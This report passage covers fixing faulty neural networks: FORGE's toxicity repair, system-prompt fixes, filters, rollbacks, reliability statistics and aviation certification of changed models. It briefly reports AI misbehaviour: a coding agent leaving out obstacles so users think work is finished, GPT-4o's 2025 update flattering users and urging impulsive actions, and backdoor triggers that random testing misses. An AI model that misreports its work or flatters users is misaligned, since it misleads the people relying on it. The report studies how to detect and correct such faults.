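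WARP also proves that the label stays the same if the numbers entering the repaired layer change by less than a certain amount. The operator can't tell from the proof which rewordings stay within that limit. Checking would mean running each one through the model, which would reveal the label anyway.

### FORGE: a partial proof for toxic text

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, adapt WARP to models that write text. They repair models that produce toxic text after prompts mentioning people's gender or sex. The method works through one prompt at a time:

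1. Let the model complete the prompt, always taking the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. After each token, a toxicity classifier rates the text so far from 0 to 1. Toxicity begins where the rating first exceeds 0.1.
2. Remove each of the last five tokens in turn and rate the text again. The token whose removal lowers the rating most is the one to replace.
3. Try the 30 highest-scoring tokens in that position and rate the results. The highest-scoring acceptable token becomes the target, and the top few toxic ones go on a list to suppress.
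4. Solve for the smallest change to the final layer that puts the target at least 0.1 ahead of every token on that list. Further inequalities preserve the model's first choices earlier in the text, in 50 neutral prompts and in prompts it has already repaired.
5. Complete the prompt again with the new weights. Keep the change unless the toxicity rating of the whole text has risen by more than 0.02. Otherwise, undo it and try again with the toxic token added to the list.
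6. Move along the text to the next place where toxicity begins, and repeat up to 15 times.

For example, suppose the numbers entering the final layer in step 4 are (2, 1). The toxic token has the weights (1, 1), so it scores 3, and the target token has the weights (1, 0.4), so it scores 2.4. The target has to gain 0.7 on the toxic token to lead by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the weights, raises the target's weights to (1.14, 0.47) and lowers the toxic token's to (0.86, 0.93). The target then scores 2.75 and the toxic token scores 2.65.

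These inequalities are exact, unlike WARP's, because no units follow the final layer. That layer has about 38.6 million weights even in the smallest GPT-2, so FORGE allows only changes that combine four fixed patterns across the vocabulary, which leaves 3,072 unknowns.

### What FORGE certifies

A solution from the solver proves that the target outscores the suppressed tokens at the repaired position, provided the text before that position is the same. It also proves that the protected first choices keep their lead over the competitors in the inequalities. It doesn't prove that the target is the model's first choice, because a token that isn't one of the suppressed ones could score higher.

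The proof is also of little use if the model doesn't decode greedily. Many chatbots choose tokens at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Under the standard formula, a model choosing between the two tokens with a lead of 0.1 would still pick the toxic one about 47% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require a lead of about 2.9.

A separate certificate covers the whole text. Each change that FORGE keeps can raise the toxicity rating by at most 0.02 for the prompt under repair. This limits the harm from each step but doesn't guarantee an improvement, and in principle 15 repairs could raise the rating by 0.3. The certificate also depends entirely on the classifier, so it accepts insults that the classifier misses and counts harmless sentences as faults if the classifier rates them as toxic.

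Both certificates cover only the prompts used in the repair. For GPT-2, Hsu and colleagues started with 42 prompts, only nine of which needed repair. The solver proposed 17 changes, and FORGE kept 16. Each of the nine repairs left no part of the text above the toxicity threshold.

The evidence for other prompts comes from tests. Hsu and colleagues tried 1,886 new prompts on five models, and also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. They compared the final-layer repair with a version of FORGE that uses AlphaEdit's method on earlier layers, and with LoRA fine-tuning. Each cell gives the change in average toxicity, then the change in perplexity:

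| Model | FORGE, final layer | FORGE, AlphaEdit method | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −70.9%, +7.4% | −91.4%, +3.1% | −67.8%, +26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −75.5%, +6.9% | −71.6%, +0.4% | −46.7%, +108.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −90.1%, +6.3% | −70.5%, +0.1% | −58.5%, +20.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −87.3%, +20.4% | −88.0%, +20.0% | −32.4%, +69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −75.9%, +11.9% | −93.7%, +10.5% | −18.8%, +187.6% |

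Both versions of FORGE clearly beat LoRA here. The AlphaEdit version offers no proof about individual tokens, but it reduced toxicity more than the other version on three of the five models. Hsu and colleagues suggest that which version works better depends on where in the network the toxicity arises. When they switched off layers one at a time, layers near the end mattered most in Qwen2.5-3B, and a layer about two-thirds of the way through mattered most in Llama-3.2-1B. They report this test for only these two models.

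Fine-tuning all the weights did much worse than repairing the final layer, raising perplexity by between 407% and nearly 30,000%. Part of that damage came from training too long. The researchers also tried stopping GPT-2's training once perplexity had risen by a set amount. With the tightest limit, fine-tuning reduced the difference in toxicity between demographic groups by 82.6% and raised perplexity by 22.9%, compared with 72.3% and 7.4% for the final-layer repair. An operator who cares mainly about the difference between groups could reasonably prefer the fine-tuned model.

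The largest of the five models has about 3 billion weights, so these results don't show how well FORGE would work on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

### Adding instructions or a filter

An operator can also try to fix a model without changing its weights. The quickest way is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the operator places before every conversation. As part of the input, the instruction makes some answers more likely, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow it. It may work in short conversations but fail in long ones, or when a user asks for the opposite. It can also change answers that were already fine.

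Suppose a coding agent sometimes fails to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. The user may then think the work is finished when it isn't. The operator could add an instruction to report every obstacle.

The instruction would be in the agent's software, not the model, so developers using the same model in other software would need to add and test a similar instruction. The test should compare the same tasks with and without the instruction and count both invented and unreported obstacles. Such comparisons can be large. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compared two of its models in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

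An output filter checks the model's text before the user sees it, and blocks or replaces anything that breaks a rule. For toxicity, the filter is usually another neural network, which will miss some insults and block some harmless text, such as a news report that quotes an insult. The filter doesn't change the model, so the fault returns if someone uses the model without the filter.

When the rule is exact, a filter can provide a guarantee that is hard to get by changing the weights. For example, a filter could look up every package name in the model's output in an official index and remove the ones that aren't there. If it finds every name in the text, no unregistered package reaches the user, whatever the prompt. But if an attacker has already registered a malicious package under a name the model invented, the name passes the filter. To exclude it, the specification would have to be "safe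 package" instead of "existing package", and a lookup can't check whether a package is safe.

### Going back to an earlier version

If an update caused the fault, the operator can restore the previous version, provided they kept it. This is called a rollback. It doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, and the operator already knows how the old version behaves in service. But a rollback undoes the update's improvements, including any fixes for older faults.

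In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful when tested alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

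The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, and none of the tests required before a launch measured flattery. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. It began rolling back the update on Monday, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

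The instruction gave OpenAI time to make a slower but more complete fix. Afterwards, the company said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

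## How much testing can show about an unguaranteed fix

An operator has to judge a best-effort fix by running the changed model. A fairly small test can show whether the fix did more good than harm. A larger one can show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, or one in a million if each trial is easy to run. No practical amount of testing can show the extreme reliability required of aircraft controls. Any test result holds only while the inputs in service resemble those in the test.

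### From fresh test cases to full release

A sound check of a best-effort fix has five steps:

1. Collect fresh test cases. Most should be a random sample of real inputs, with a separate set of the kind that used to fail. Nobody should have used any of them to make the fix, tune it or choose it over other candidates.
2. Before running anything, write down which results would sink the fix, and which failures are so serious that one is too many.
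3. Run the old and new models on the same inputs. Count the repairs (wrong before, right now) and the negative flips (right before, wrong now).
4. Run the new model beside the old one in service. Both receive the live inputs, but only the old model's answers take effect. Engineers call this shadow mode.
5. Release the new model to a small share of users and enlarge that share in stages, with the old model ready to take over again.

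Testing both models on the same inputs makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the old model gets 300 of 10,000 fresh inputs wrong, and the new one corrects 120 of these but breaks 30 others, a net gain of 90. Only the 150 inputs on which the models differ in correctness affect this figure, and chance typically shifts it by about the square root of 150, or 12. Doubling that gives a rough 95% range of 66 to 114. If the operator had tested each model on a separate sample of 10,000, the same error counts would give a wider range, about 45 to 135, because one sample might have been harder by chance.

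Shadow mode makes large comparisons practical because people need to review only the inputs on which the models disagree. But this review misses mistakes that both models make. Shadow mode also works poorly when a model's output affects its next input. If the old model is steering the car, for example, the cameras don't record the views from where the new model would have driven it.

### The bound from a clean test

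Suppose the new model fails on a share p of all inputs. It handles one random input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate that a clean test rules out with 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

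After 3,000 tests without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This means that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most about one time in 20.

The same formula gives the size of test needed for a given target. A developer needs about 30 million failure-free miles to show that a self-driving system has fewer than one failure in 10 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 16 months to cover that distance. Showing that a system matches human drivers on deaths takes longer, because American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation that this would take 275 million miles without a death, or twelve and a half years for the same hundred cars.

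A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the operator who wanted to show a bound of 0.1% would need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. In safety-critical work, engineers usually remove the fault and restart the test count from zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) warn in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that even this can give too favorable a result, because the failure also casts doubt on the assumptions behind the assessment.

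Trying many fixes also weakens the bound. Suppose an operator tests 20 fixes, each with a true failure rate of 0.1% and each on its own set of 3,000 inputs. The chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 64%. An operator who reports only the test of a fix that passed claims far more confidence than the evidence supports, and should test that fix again on new inputs.

### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

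For some very strict requirements, the formula gives impractically long test times. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, an operator needs about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

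They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were fixed. But the last bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

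The other shortcut is to run three separately written programs and use the majority output. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Anyone relying on independence has to show that joint failures are extremely rare, which takes as much testing as before. A repaired network and its predecessor would be especially unlikely to fail independently, since they share most of their weights and probably most of their faults.

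Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If a system has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. By the same formula, the observer can be 95% confident of only t/19 more hours, which is about 19 days after a year without failure.

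They were also wary of fixes, because a failed repair might leave the fault in place and might also introduce a new one, which could do any amount of harm. They thought they could gain confidence in a fix only by running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They cited evidence that in some large systems, after a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

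The limit still holds because it follows from the arithmetic, and faster computers only shorten each test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, accept that simulation now allows much longer tests. But the simulator may be unrealistic, and the program that marks the answers may be wrong. For example, a billion simulated miles can't show how a self-driving car handles glare that blinds its camera if the simulator never produces that glare.

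Butler and Finelli also deny that one numerical limit applies to every system, since a system that acts rarely but runs quickly can be an exception. They calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that a system receiving one input a month meets their extreme target. A system that receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, would need over a million years of testing. An operator whose model makes one important decision a month may therefore be able to show a great deal by testing, provided someone can supply millions of realistic cases and the right answer to each.

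### Whether the old version's record counts

Suppose the old model has handled 30 million requests with no serious failure other than the fault the operator has just fixed. As Salako and colleagues describe IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, past use counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, so the operator could not credit the new model with that record. They consider this too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system and the old record is still relevant. However, it is hard to work out how much of the record to count.

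Whenever the new model fails, either the old model would have failed too or the input is a negative flip. The new failure rate therefore can't exceed the old failure rate plus the negative flip rate. Based on the old model's record, its rate of serious failures, excluding the original fault, is below one in 10 million. Suppose the operator replays three million logged requests through both models, which disagree on 2,000, and reviewers find no serious negative flips. The rate of such flips is then below one in a million, so the new model's rate of serious failures, with the same exclusion, is below 1.1 in a million. The bounds on the old model's failures and on negative flips each have 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90%.

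Almost all of that total comes from the flips, so the old record hasn't made the new model look much safer than the replay alone could. But it meant reviewers had to judge only 2,000 requests instead of three million.

Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Salako, Zhao and other researchers, mostly at City, University of London, have developed a more general approach called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, assessors start with a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and update it as test results arrive. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In the conservative version, assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, then use the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

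Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, work through an example in which an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

Before any tests, the two doubts (1% and 10%) could add up to 11%. In the worst case, the new system then fails every time with probability 0.11 and fails at a rate of 0.001 with probability 0.89. Its expected failure rate is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.001, or about 0.111. Clean tests of the new system quickly bring this down:

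| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

A thousand clean tests rule out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about twice in 1,000 demands, which would pass all 1,000 tests about 14% of the time. However many tests the new system passes, the assessed probability of failure never falls below 0.001, because the assessor has given no reason to think that either system is better than that.

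Littlewood and colleagues can remove this floor if the assessor has some confidence that the old system was perfect. An assessor can have that confidence in a simple shutdown program, but nobody can have it in a network that has just needed a fix.

The 90% figure also needs support. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often fixes in similar circumstances have made a system worse. For neural networks, the published record is not encouraging, because two of the three groups of methods that You and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on average. A paired comparison on fresh inputs is better evidence, though it provides little information about failures too rare to appear in it.

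Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 demands or on half of all demands. With that prior, 1,000 clean tests rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure rate of 0.0001. Now suppose the new system is the same in the good case but fails only once in 1,000 demands in the bad one. It could easily pass 1,000 tests even in the bad case, so its expected failure rate after passing them is about 0.00036. Using the old system's prior would therefore understate the new system's expected failure rate by a factor of more than three.

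A longer record for the old system doesn't always help either. Salako and colleagues find that it can reduce the testing the new version needs, but only up to a point, after which the requirement grows again. Their stated beliefs allow for the possibility that the old version is excellent and the change has made it just bad enough to miss the target. The better the old version's record, the more weight the worst-case prior puts on that combination. They expect most assessors to find it implausible, but an assessor who wants to exclude it has to give evidence against it.

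Strong prior confidence in the new version can also reduce the testing needed. To show fewer than one failure in 100 million with 95% confidence, an operator would normally need 300 million clean trials. Salako and colleagues put the number at 75.5 million for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the rate is below one in 10 billion. The reduction is large, but the assessor must already be confident of a failure rate 100 times lower than the one the trials are meant to show.

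These results assume that each demand has the same chance of failure, that demands are independent, that the tests resemble real use and that the operator notices every failure. Successive video frames from one drive are far from independent, so 3,000 of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent tests. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the method to assessors who doubt the independence assumption.

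### How fast to release a fix

A staged release uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how large each stage can be. They start from the assessor's confidence, before release, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. For the rest of the prior, they assume the worst case, which is a fault of middling frequency. A frequent fault would already have shown up, and a very rare one probably won't show up in the next stage.

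The table gives the initial confidence needed for a 95% chance that the next stage passes without a mishap:

| Size of next stage, compared with all safe use so far | Confidence needed before release |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| Ten times as much | 93% |

Bishop and colleagues consider vehicles, which a factory can add only gradually. If production is constant, a year of safe operation supports about another 1.45 years at the five-times level, because the growing fleet accumulates operating time faster. Software can spread much faster. Suppose an operator runs a model with the fix on 1% of its traffic for a day and then switches everyone over. The trial covers the equivalent of about 14 minutes of full traffic, so at the five-times level it supports only about 72 minutes of operation after the switch.

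With the same 92% confidence, the operator could instead run the model for one day each at 1%, 5% and 30% before releasing it to everyone. With 50% confidence, a clean day at 1% would support only about five more hours at 1%.

Each stage also has to last long enough for people to notice failures. OpenAI had finished releasing a GPT-4o update before it became clear that the update made the model flatter users. If users take a week to report a certain kind of harm, a day without reports is no evidence that the harm isn't happening. If the operator changes the model again partway through a stage, the results from before the change describe the previous version.

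The initial confidence is the weak part of this method. Bishop and colleagues note that expensive, carefully checked systems have gone into service with terrible faults, such as the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. They don't expect anyone to be very confident that a self-driving car for public roads is free of dangerous faults. For such cars they use the method only as an approximation, for a short early period when even a car with a small failure rate would be unlikely to have a mishap. Similarly, a large neural network will certainly make ordinary mistakes, so its operator can apply the table only to a narrowly defined kind of serious failure.

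### When the bounds fail, and what a region proof withstands

The 3/n formula doesn't apply if the operator tests a fix on the cases used to make it. A model that had memorized 3,000 corrected answers would pass all 3,000 tests but might fail on every new input. The same problem develops more slowly when a team spends years choosing fixes by their scores on the same test set. A region proof avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a sample.

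Changes in use after release are harder to guard against. Suppose a fixed classifier fails on 5% of snow pictures and on nothing else, and snow pictures make up 1% of the test. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, so it has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. In winter, when 40% of the pictures contain snow, it fails on 2% of all inputs, which is 20 times the 0.1% bound from the test.

The operator can test snow pictures separately, but bounding the failure rate at 0.1% in each category takes 3,000 tests per category without a failure. The operator can also give difficult inputs a larger share of the test than they have in real use, so that the measured failure rate tends to overestimate the real one. For a vehicle that moves to a new environment, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting a weighted part of the earlier record instead of all or none of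 it, though someone still has to justify the weight.

A region proof still holds if some inputs become more or less common, as long as all inputs stay inside the region. For example, a proof that covers every snow picture the camera can produce still holds in a snowy winter. If the operator replaces the camera and the new pictures fall outside the region, the proof no longer applies to them.

A statistical bound gives no protection against an adversary. A failure that affects one input in a billion is negligible when inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. Random testing is also very unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger. A proof that covers a region of inputs holds no matter who chooses the input, but only inside that region. If it covers only tiny changes in brightness, an attacker can make a larger change.

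The proof may also be wrong or rest on a wrong description of the system. Strigini (2025) shows how much this matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of a proof that the probability of failure is at most one in 10 million, but thinks it could be one in 100 if the proof is wrong. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the proof. A guaranteed fix therefore needs testing too, especially of the proof's assumptions.

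One such assumption is that real inputs fall inside the proved region. When the region is a set of boxes, a computer can check this without knowing the right answers, so an operator can check millions of live inputs. If three million independent inputs all fall inside, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million fall outside. Tao and colleagues' repair of the collision-avoidance network N2,9 covers the whole valid input space, so nearly every input should pass. If the region were a small box around one handwritten digit, almost no inputs would pass, and the operator would have to judge the fix mainly by its test results. The same check can keep running after release and send any input outside the region to a person or a simpler backup system.

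## How aviation certification treats a changed model

Aviation regulators accept a failure that could destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Since nobody can test software for that long, regulators judge it largely by how its developers specified, wrote and checked it. A developer who changes an ordinary program can usually show which parts the change affects and recheck only those. This is much harder with a neural network. In autumn 2026, the main European rules and the international standard for approving neural networks were still drafts.

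### How ordinary airborne software gets approved

Most developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C, which both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. Engineers first work out what could happen if a function failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet:

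| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision in the code |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | The main requirements, with no target for the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The same software can have different levels in different uses. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a network that identifies the lamps connected to an aircraft's electronics. The network is level D when used for cabin lighting and level A when used for emergency lighting.

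The developer breaks the requirements down until each is detailed enough to program, records which code implements which requirement, and writes tests from the requirements. If some code never runs when every requirement is tested, then a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code does something that no requirement calls for.

Suppose a program should warn the crew 300 meters before the aircraft reaches its selected altitude, but a wrong constant delays the warning until 200 meters before. The developer corrects the constant and uses the records to find every requirement, piece of code and test that depends on it. After repeating the reviews and tests for those items, the developer releases the program under a new version number. The evidence for the rest of the program remains valid because the change can't affect those parts.

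### Why a retrained network doesn't fit

The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same few instructions on different numbers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore run all of its code and reach 100% coverage, whether the network is good or useless. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, because much of the intended behavior exists only in the training data.

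A fix often replaces only the file of weights. DO-178C lets a developer verify a data file separately from the program that reads it, which works well for something like a table of engine limits. But the developer must be able to verify all the behavior that results from the file's contents, which for a file of weights is everything the network does.

Changing one weight can alter a network's output across the whole input space, so the developer can't easily identify behavior that a fix doesn't change. But REASSURE, Fu and Li's patching method, comes with a proof that outputs stay the same in every linear region that doesn't touch a patched one, so earlier test results from those regions should still be valid. Most other repair methods have no similar guarantee, and after using one a developer may have to collect all the evidence about the network's behavior again.

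### What a proof can replace under DO-333

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about software. For example, a developer could prove that a program never divides by zero instead of testing it with many unusual inputs.

For the proof, the developer must write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, use a method that never declares a false property true, and justify every assumption. The verifiers used in region repair can meet the second requirement. Justifying the assumptions takes more work, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds its results.

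When proofs replace tests of the code, the developer must show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains nothing unintended. These checks replace measuring which lines the tests exercised. Some tests are still necessary on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because a proof about code doesn't show that the hardware runs it correctly.

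Completeness is the hardest of these for a network. Tao and colleagues proved that their repaired collision-avoidance network meets five safety properties, but those properties don't determine the right advisory in every situation. For a network that finds runways in camera images, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a runway. A proof can replace tests of the written properties, but the rest of the network's behavior needs other evidence.

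### EASA's objectives for machine learning

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, sets out what the agency expects from developers of networks. It is guidance and not yet law, though EASA can apply it to individual projects. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight.

Its central idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until the model meets its requirements and also handles new and difficult inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues connect these objectives with it:

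| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define the required data quality and check the data against it |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and evaluate the model on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them |
| LM-04 | Give a numerical bound on how far performance could drop on new inputs |
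| LM-06 | Show that converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer doesn't make it worse |

A fix affects several of these. If the developer used failures from the test data to make the fix, that data is no longer independent, so LM-05 requires new test data. A bound calculated for the old model under LM-04 doesn't automatically hold for the new one. LM-06 applies whenever the developer rounds the repaired weights, and rounding can break a repair that has no margin.

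Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it works correctly, which can be expensive. Under LM-03, a developer who argues that a repair is correct because the method guarantees it probably has to qualify the software that performs the method. Checking the result is easier. For a finite list of inputs, the developer can run the finished network on every one, so the argument no longer depends on the linear-program solver. For a region, the argument depends on the verifier, which needs qualifying unless a second program can check its proofs. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

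EASA also expects evidence of robustness in unusual or adverse conditions and of stability, meaning that small input changes cause only small output changes. A region proof suits stability particularly well because it covers every small change, while tests cover only a sample.

### The bearing-life estimator

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace tried out such proofs in a project called ForMuLA and published their report in April 2023. The project's network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so an error doesn't directly affect an aircraft in flight.

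According to EASA, the project used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to examine the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether the network behaved as intended. A stability requirement for such an estimator might be that the estimate changes by no more than ten hours if each vibration reading changes by no more than the sensor's error. An intended behavior might be that the estimate never rises as vibration increases. That requirement compares the outputs for two inputs, so most of the region-repair methods described earlier couldn't enforce it, though a suitable verifier might be able to check it.

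A network that always answers "100 hours" would meet both requirements. To find out whether the estimates are right, engineers have to compare them statistically with records of bearings that wore out. They also need statistics to judge whether the recorded bearings represent those in service.

Statistics can also extend a proof that works only near individual inputs. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 recordings at random and prove stability around every one of them. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that the proof would fail for fewer than 0.1% of recordings from the same source. They have proved stability only around the 3,000 recordings and estimated how often the proof would work for others. After a fix changes the weights, they would have to repeat the proofs, but they could reuse the recordings if nobody had used them to make the fix.

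EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet key objectives of its concept paper, but the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. A follow-on research project, MLEAP, studied practical ways to measure generalization, data quality and robustness.

### Changing a network after approval

EASA doesn't currently intend to allow a safety-related network to keep learning in flight. It explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers must train the network offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. They must also monitor the network in service for falling performance and new risks.

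Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the developer must analyze the impact of any change to the aircraft's computing platform or the development environment to determine which objectives need reassessment. The earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over. The developer must also keep records that trace each version of the model from the raw data to the final weights. For a repaired network, those records should include the list of failures, the specification, the solver's settings and every layer the developer tried.

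The guidance doesn't discuss individual repair methods, but what each method changes on the aircraft suggests how much work it will cause:

| Fix | What changes on the aircraft | What the developer probably has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | The weights | Performance, stability and robustness, along with any new training data |
| APRNN or ProRepair | The weights | Performance, stability and robustness outside the proved region |
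| Two-channel repair | The weights and the program that runs the network | The network's behavior, and the program's correctness, memory use and speed |
| REASSURE | Additional units | Outputs in and beside the patched regions, and the program's memory use and speed |

On this view, a repair that keeps the network's structure has a large practical advantage because the developer doesn't have to show that new software meets DO-178C.

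### Rules and standards still in draft

On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. They set general requirements for all kinds of aviation, including an initial limit on how critical an AI system may be.

AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue a second proposal in 2026, meant to connect the general requirements with existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal. Anyone planning a fix therefore could not yet rely on the final wording.

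The guidance is also changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that work with little or no human involvement. The comment period closed on August 12.

EASA's rules will probably depend on a standard that the industry is still writing. EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards organizations, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Their planned standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would do for networks roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The standard missed that date, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page later listed it as a draft due on December 31, 2026, with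 supporting material to follow in June 2027.

The draft adds a stage for data and training before the usual software and hardware development. Engineers would check the models and the data processing they need as a single unit. The first edition would cover only networks that learn offline from labeled examples, and only up to level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

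SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model like any other software, so it qualifies only if it is correct. But a qualified model may still have "open problem reports". Each report records a known fault in an approved product, and the developer has to justify leaving it there. An operator who finds a rare and harmless mistake may therefore be able to document it instead of fixing it, which avoids the risk that the fix breaks something else.

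### Where the FAA differs

EASA began by writing general guidance, while the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. A developer proposes to the FAA how to show that a particular system is safe, and the two record what they agree on in an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, and plans to approve only learned AI at first.

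Collins used this process for a network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D because the pilot makes the decision. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the FAA approved the method for showing compliance and did not relax its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger program.

The case is easier than most because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. If that algorithm is reliable, a developer can use it to check the network's answers on any number of inputs. After a fix, the developer could compare millions of recommendations from the old network, the new one and the algorithm. Many perception tasks have no such algorithm.

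The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 focuses on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for characteristics of the model itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input does). They then have to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

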